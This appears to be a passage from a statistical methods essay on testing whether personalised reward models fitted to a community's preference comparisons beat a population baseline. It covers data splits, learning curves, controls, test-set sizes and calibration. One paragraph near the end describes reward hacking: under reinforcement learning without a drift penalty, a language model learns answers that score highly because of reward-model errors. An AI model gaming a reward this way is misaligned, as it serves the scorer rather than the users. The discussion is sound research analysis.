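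People can't express different tastes by choosing between two similar answers, and Zhang and colleagues found that PRISM's answers hardly differ in the values they express. SynthesizeMe partly addresses this by keeping only pairs on which five language-model judges disagreed strongly. Even on the PRISM pairs that remained, three trained personalised methods scored between 54% and 58% with the 8-billion-parameter model, well below the ordinary reward model's 63.3%. But the filter may not have selected pairs that divide people by taste, since language models may also disagree when a pair is difficult or the answers are equally good.

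The baseline may also already capture some individual differences. Kirk and colleagues point out that people with different preferences tend to ask different questions, so a model trained on everyone can learn which answers suit the people who ask each kind. If religious participants ask most of the questions about prayer, for example, the baseline will learn their preferences on that subject without any data on who they are. Adapting the model to each person then improves its predictions less. If this explanation is right, personalisation should help more when everyone answers the same set prompts, which is partly the case in Community Alignment.

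The gains are small across several methods, including those that don't rely on frozen embeddings. On present evidence, the most likely explanation seems to be that users differ only modestly and the baseline already learns something from the prompt. But a dataset of fixed prompts with clearly contrasting answers could still reveal larger differences between users.

### What follows for groups

None of these experiments fitted a reward model to the pooled comparisons of a country, a demographic category or a community. Pooling makes it easier to collect enough comparisons. By the earlier rule, if a group splits 55/45, fitting eight weights without a prior takes about 800 comparisons to match a baseline that predicts 50%. Few individuals would make that many, but 100 members of the group could make eight each.

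Pooling can't help if preferences differ between individuals but not between groups. In the approximation above, the possible gain in accuracy is proportional to the variance τ², so if group membership explained 10% of the variance between users, adapting perfectly to the group would deliver 10% of the gain from adapting perfectly to each person. If adapting to each person could add at most 3.5 points, adapting to the group could add at most about 0.35. Membership of a tightly knit community might explain much more of the variance than nationality does.

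The available results on demographic information are mixed. In one comparison, SynthesizeMe gives the language-model judge a PRISM participant's demographic details instead of their past choices. This raised accuracy by 3.3 points for the smallest of three judges and by 1.3 for the middle one, but lowered it by 0.5 for the largest. The smallest judge was barely better than chance without the details, so it had the most room to improve. In the experiment by Kirk and colleagues, a prompt based on demographic details did about as well as one with a summary of the participant's own preferences. Neither experiment tested a model fitted to a group's comparisons.

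Eldagla and colleagues divided 941 Community Alignment users at random into halves and fitted a population baseline to each. The two baselines predicted each half's choices almost equally well, differing by only 0.2 points, so several hundred users chosen at random don't form a distinctive group. Changing the dataset made a much larger difference. A baseline fitted to PRISM predicted 59.8% of choices in Community Alignment, compared with 63.6% for the off-the-shelf model and 70.5% for a baseline fitted to Community Alignment itself.

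The two datasets differ in their participants, prompts and chatbots, so the gap of more than ten points can't be attributed to people's preferences alone. Because of the gap, though, a developer should check that the shared part suits a community's material before adapting it. If it doesn't, the community's comparisons may raise accuracy by correcting for unfamiliar prompts, even if its members have much the same tastes as everyone else.

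Existing data could support a first test on nations. PRISM includes samples of 300 people each from Britain and the United States, so even 15 pairs per person would give 4,500 comparisons per country. Its other participants came through 33 country-specific studies, with an average of fewer than 30 people in each. Community Alignment could support a similar test if researchers kept all its languages. For a community with its own topics, such as a religious order or a patients' group, a developer would have to collect new comparisons, because the questions its members care about may hardly appear in any of the three datasets.

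## Testing whether the comparisons were enough

A developer can check whether a group's comparisons were enough by fitting the reward model to some of them and using it to predict the rest. The check often takes more comparisons than the fitting. Beleites, Neugebauer and colleagues (2012) found this in *Sample Size Planning for Classification Models* when they trained software to identify cells from the light the cells scatter. With about 20 training examples of each cell type, the software recognised around 90% of white blood cells. Showing a 90% rate with an interval no more than 10 points wide would take about 140 test cells.

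### Splitting the data

None of the group's comparisons may be used to train the shared part of the model, or the group is no longer unseen. Within the group, all the pairs from one conversation should go on the same side of the train-test split. Pairs made from one set of PRISM ratings overlap, so a model fitted to some of them can predict the others without learning anything general about the person's tastes. Eldagla and colleagues kept each prompt's comparisons on one side of the split in their synthetic data for a similar reason. A trained model could otherwise memorise which response wins on a prompt, while an untrained baseline would gain nothing, so dividing a prompt's comparisons favours the adapted model. If several members judged the same prompt, all their judgements should also go on one side.

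A developer who wants to predict the preferences of a randomly drawn group member should also test the model on members who supplied none of the comparisons used to adapt it. Otherwise the result partly measures how well the model fits the people who supplied those comparisons.

A bad split can make a model look much more accurate than it is. When Beleites and colleagues split individual measurements at random, their software recognised 91% of the cells from one breast-cancer line. When they kept each batch of cells on one side of the split, it recognised only 31%, compared with about 20% for guessing.

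### Drawing the curve

The developer can then draw the group's learning curve:

1. Set aside the test conversations, and don't use them to make any choice about the model, such as the strength of a penalty.
2. Put the remaining comparisons in random order. Fit the model to the first 5, then to the first 10, 20, 40 and 80.
3. Score each fitted model and the population baseline on the same test pairs, and record the difference in accuracy.
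4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with about 50 new random orders, and average the differences at each budget.
5. Plot the averages against n, with an interval around each.

Each set of comparisons contains the previous one, so an improvement between 20 and 40 comparisons reflects the 20 added comparisons rather than a different sample. The test must be repeated because any one set of five may be unusual.

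The spread between repeats is not a confidence interval. If the community supplied only 80 comparisons, every order ends with the same 80, so the spread at that budget is zero. All the repeats also share one test set, so their spread leaves out the variation that comes from which pairs happen to be in it. Beleites and colleagues give the same warning about repeated cross-validation. In one of their simulations, small test sets produced two dips in a learning curve where the software was actually doing exceptionally well.

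Resampling the people gives a better interval. The developer draws group members at random with replacement, separately for fitting and for testing, and repeats the calculation for each draw. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) similarly resamples whole questions, because paraphrases of one question are not independent.

Suppose the standard is a gain of at least 2 points over the baseline. An estimated gain of 3.5 points with an interval from 2.2 to 4.8 meets it, and the developer can stop collecting comparisons. The developer can also stop if the curve has flattened and the whole interval lies below 2, as with a gain of 0.3 and an interval from −0.8 to 1.4. If the interval around the same gain runs from −3.0 to 3.6, the test set is too small to tell whether the standard is met.

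A flat curve might still rise later. In the earlier formula for combining a group's answers with the population average, a k of 200 gives the group's data 17% of the weight at 40 comparisons and 29% at 80. A rise that slow is easy to miss. But a k that large means groups typically differ by only about 3.5 points, so collecting more comparisons would help little.

Checking five budgets also raises the chance that one passes by luck. If adaptation adds exactly the required 2 points, each 95% interval has a 2.5% chance of lying wholly above 2, and the chance that at least one of the five does so could be as high as 12.5%. Using 99% intervals at every budget brings this back to 2.5% or less. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, offers Holm's procedure, a less conservative correction. It applies the correction to every comparison the developer ran, including any the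 developer would prefer not to report. Alternatively, the developer can choose the budget on one set of conversations and test only that budget on another.

### Four controls

A rising curve can have causes other than the group's tastes, and a flat one can come from a weak method. Four controls separate these explanations:

| Control | What the developer does | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Population baseline | Leaves the group's weights at the population's values | Accuracy that comes from preferences everyone shares |
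| Another group's weights | Fits the same number of comparisons from other people | A gain that anyone's comparisons would have produced |
| Shuffled labels | Picks each pair's winner by coin toss and refits | Clues in the data that give away the answer |
| Planted signal | Inserts a known preference and tries to recover it | A method too weak to find a preference of that size |

The second control should ideally use outsiders' judgements of the community's own prompts. The community's comparisons may help only because they teach the model about unfamiliar topics, and in that case outsiders' judgements of the same prompts would help as much.

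With shuffled labels, accuracy should fall to 50%. Eldagla and colleagues got 50.6% on PRISM and 49.8% on Community Alignment. The shuffling has to happen before any other processing. The fault they found in the *LoRe* code put brackets around whichever response the data listed as rejected. If a developer shuffles the raw labels, the code puts brackets around the new "rejected" responses and accuracy stays near 98%, which reveals the fault. If the developer shuffles after the brackets are added, they no longer match the labels, so accuracy falls to 50% and the faulty code passes the test.

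The planted signal should be about as large as the gain the developer hopes to find. The one in PRISM described earlier was very strong, so recovering it is little evidence that the test could detect a two-point effect. To plant a smaller signal, the developer could choose a trait on which 4% of pairs differ, such as whether a response names a source, and relabel those pairs so that the response with the source is always preferred. If the baseline predicts half of the relabelled pairs correctly, a model that learns the preference gains 2 points of accuracy. Relabelling pairs also tests whether the model's embeddings capture the trait, whereas adding a signal directly to the embeddings does not. Only about three of 80 adaptation comparisons would then show the planted preference, which helps explain why small gains are hard to learn.

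A fifth check, which requires few resources, is to draw people at random from the general population, treat them as a community and run the whole procedure. If it often finds a gain for such invented communities, something in the procedure is wrong. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* uses a similar check, comparing two samples from the same model, where the true difference is zero.

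### How many test comparisons

If a model's accuracy on N independent test comparisons is p, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/N).

At 70% accuracy, 100 test comparisons give a margin of about 9 points either way. A margin of 2 points takes about 2,000.

The developer mostly needs the difference between two models, which is easier to measure if both predict the same pairs. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends analysing the difference on each question instead of comparing two averages, because much of the luck in a test set affects both models equally. In a comparison with two options, exactly one model is right whenever they disagree. Suppose they disagree on 10% of pairs and the adapted model is 1 point more accurate. It must then be right on 5.5% of all pairs where the baseline is wrong, and wrong on 4.5% where the baseline is right. The number of test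 comparisons needed is

N = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.10 / 0.01² ≈ 7,800.

Here 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the gain (the test's *power*), while 0.10 is the rate of disagreement and 0.01 is the gain. Testing the models on separate pairs would take about 36,000 pairs for each model. The standard formula in *evalci* would give a similar number because it assumes the two models' results are independent, but the library can also simulate models that tend to succeed on the same items.

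Detecting a gain of 2 points is easier and takes about 2,000 test comparisons, but this shows only that the gain is above zero. If the standard is a gain of at least 2 points and the true gain is exactly 2, the estimate will fall below 2 half the time, and the interval will almost never lie entirely above 2. If the true gain is 3 points, the developer has to distinguish 3 from 2, which again takes about 7,800 comparisons.

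The developer can avoid most of this labelling by first running both models on the unlabelled test pairs to find where their predictions differ. Pairs on which the models agree don't affect the difference in accuracy, so members need to judge only the others, about 780 of the 7,800. If the adapted model is right on 55% of these, the other model is right on 45%, and the adapted model's overall gain is 10% of that 10-point difference, or 1 point. These labels only work for comparing these two models, and they don't give either model's overall accuracy. Labelling 780 pairs still takes nearly ten times the largest adaptation budget in the procedure above.

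All these figures assume independent test comparisons. If members supply several each, the developer should use a *clustered* standard error. To calculate it, the developer scores each comparison +1 if only the adapted model is right, −1 if only the baseline is right and 0 otherwise, then subtracts the average score from each and adds up the results for each member. The developer then squares each member's total, adds the squares, takes the square root of the sum and divides it by N, the number of test comparisons.

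This adjustment can be large. On a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one, so the questions gave only as much precision as about 1,000 independent ones. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a 2026 finding by Messing that the standard errors in typical language-model evaluations are 40% to 60% too small. If a standard error is half the size it should be, the developer needs four times as many test comparisons as planned to get the intended precision.

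### Pooling groups

Few communities will supply thousands of test comparisons, but a developer who serves many communities can pool their results. For example, 200 test comparisons from each of 40 communities make 8,000. The pooled test shows whether adapting the reward model with, say, 20 comparisons helps communities on average, but not whether it helps a particular one.

Suppose the average gain is 1 point. If the models disagree on 10% of pairs, sampling noise alone gives each community's measured gain a standard deviation of 2.2 points, or a margin of error of more than 4 points either way. The developer therefore can't tell which communities benefit, but the pooled data can still show how much communities differ. If the 40 measured gains have a standard deviation of 3.7 points, subtracting the noise variance leaves a true standard deviation of about 3 points. If the true gains are also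 normally distributed, adaptation would make predictions worse for more than a third of communities.

The same variation widens the interval for the average. If the developer treats all 8,000 comparisons as independent, the margin is 0.7 points, and the interval around the 1-point gain excludes zero. To claim that adaptation will help new communities, the developer has to treat the 40 communities as the sample. The margin then rises to about 1.2 points, and the interval includes zero. More test comparisons from the same 40 communities would narrow the interval only slightly, so adding communities would be better.

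### The worst-served users

Average accuracy can also hide users whom the model predicts badly. Cai and colleagues therefore report accuracy for the tenth of users with the lowest accuracy. For unseen PRISM users, their method scored 37.9% in this tenth, compared with 64.9% overall. They conclude from such results that existing methods predict unusual users' preferences poorly, and note that accuracy for the hardest users to predict is below random choice.

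The model's accuracy on the worst-predicted tenth of users would fall below 50% even if every user were equally predictable. With few test comparisons per user, the model will get several wrong for some users by chance, and those users will make up the worst tenth.

| Test comparisons per user | Average of the worst tenth if every user's true accuracy is 65% |
|---|---|
| 8 | 34% |
| 10 | 37% |
| 15 | 43% |
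| 32 | 50% |

How to interpret the 37.9% therefore depends on how many test pairs each user had. Cai and colleagues' PRISM users had six dialogues each on average, with half their data used for testing, but one dialogue can yield several pairs, so the number of dialogues doesn't give the number of test pairs. In Eldagla and colleagues' split of PRISM, users had 8 to 32 test pairs, with a median of 15. If Cai and colleagues' users also had about 15, chance would explain 22 of the 27 points between the average and the worst tenth. It could explain more, because pairs from the same ratings are not independent. The figure is compatible with little or no real difference between users.

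Comparing methods by their accuracy on the worst tenth of users has a similar problem. Removing the meta-learning from Cai and colleagues' method lowered accuracy by 1.8 points both for the worst tenth and on average. Removing the extra weight on hard-to-predict users lowered it by 0.7 points for the worst tenth and 0.4 on average, a difference well within the variation between their random splits. Both results are consistent with each component helping all users about equally.

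A sounder method is to split each user's test conversations into two halves, use one half to find the tenth of users with the lowest accuracy, and measure those users' accuracy on the other half. Bad luck on the first half doesn't affect the second, so if everyone's true accuracy is 65%, the selected users will average about 65% on the second half. The developer can then swap the halves and average the two results.

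With little data, the split-half method overestimates accuracy for the worst-served users. Suppose users' true accuracies vary around 65% with a standard deviation of 8 points, and each user has ten test comparisons. The true average of the worst tenth is 51%. The usual calculation gives about 35%, and the split-half method gives about 60%, because many of the users it selects scored low in the first half only by chance. A split-half score clearly below the average is good evidence that some users are badly served, but a score near the average may only mean that the test was too small. The same method works for groups, and for a floor such as the one for newcomers and long-standing members.

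### Calibration and new topics

Checking calibration also takes many test comparisons. If the developer sorts the test pairs into five bands by predicted probability, they need about 100 comparisons in each band, or about 500 in all, to estimate within 8 or 9 percentage points how often people chose the response the model favoured.

With fewer comparisons, the developer can fit one number s that multiplies every score gap, so the prediction becomes sigmoid(s × gap). If s is close to 1, the model's confidence is about right on average. If s is 0.67, the gaps are 1.5 times too large, as in Sur and Candès's simulation. The check uses all the test data to estimate one number, but it would miss a model that is overconfident on religious questions and underconfident on others.

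Accuracy on familiar prompts is also weak evidence of accuracy on new ones. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work that high accuracy on data like the training data does not guarantee good results in later use. The population baseline that Eldagla and colleagues fitted to PRISM, for example, did worse than an off-the-shelf model on Community Alignment. To test for this, a developer can hold out entire topics. If a community discusses diet, prayer and schooling, the developer can fit the weights on two and test on the third.

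### Whether the group likes the results

A reward model that predicts choices well may still be a poor guide for choosing responses or training a language model. Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) studied how prediction relates to these uses in *Personalized RewardBench*, using 2,830 questions, each from a different user and paired with a list of what that user wanted from an answer. For each question, a language model wrote one response that met these requirements and another designed to miss them. Human annotators rated both kinds highly for general quality, although the responses designed to miss the requirements scored slightly lower.

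The best reward model reached 75.94% in one of the three subject areas without any information about the user. The benchmark has only one question per user, so it cannot test adaptation from a few comparisons. It is relevant here mainly because of a follow-up experiment. Ma and colleagues used six general-purpose reward models in two ways. First, in *best-of-N* selection, a small language model wrote 16 answers to each question and the reward model picked one. Second, they trained the small model by reinforcement learning to produce high-scoring answers. Another language model then judged the results against each user's requirements.

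The rank correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the resulting answers was 0.26 for best-of-N and 0.37 for reinforcement learning. The most accurate of the six models led to the best answers in both tests, but the least accurate, which scored below 60% in every subject area, came second in both.

Six models are too few to support Ma and colleagues' conclusion that accuracy on their benchmark faithfully predicts performance in use. The benchmark's correlations were higher than those of two earlier personalised test sets, but random rankings of six models would produce a correlation of 0.26 or more about a third of the time, and 0.37 or more about a quarter of the time. The result also depends heavily on one model, since leaving out the least accurate one would raise the two correlations to 0.70 and 0.90. The researchers defend their rankings by noting that each accuracy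 figure is based on about 1,000 pairs per subject area, but this doesn't increase the number of models.

Reinforcement learning against a reward model can also make a language model much worse. One reward model was 63% accurate on arts questions, yet training against it cut the small model's score on those questions from 0.123 to 0.007. Ma and colleagues had switched off the usual penalty for drifting from the original model, which probably made the drop larger. Without that penalty, a language model can learn to write answers that score highly because of errors in the reward model, and those answers may look nothing like the ones in the accuracy test.

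*The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment* (2025) reports a similarly weak connection for personalised reward models that guide a language model as it writes. The rank correlation (Kendall's tau) between the reward model's accuracy and the guided model's accuracy was between 0.08 and 0.31. Methods whose reward model accuracies differed by 20 points performed almost equally well in use. A difference of one or two points after adaptation is therefore weak evidence that a community will like its chatbot's answers better.

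The developer can ask community members whether they prefer the adapted model's choices to the population baseline's. For each new prompt, the language model writes several responses, and the adapted model and the baseline each choose one. When they choose differently, members compare the two responses without knowing which model chose which. If members prefer the adapted model's choice 60% of the time, about 200 such comparisons give an 80% chance of detecting the preference. If they prefer it 55% of the time, the same chance of detection requires about 780 comparisons.
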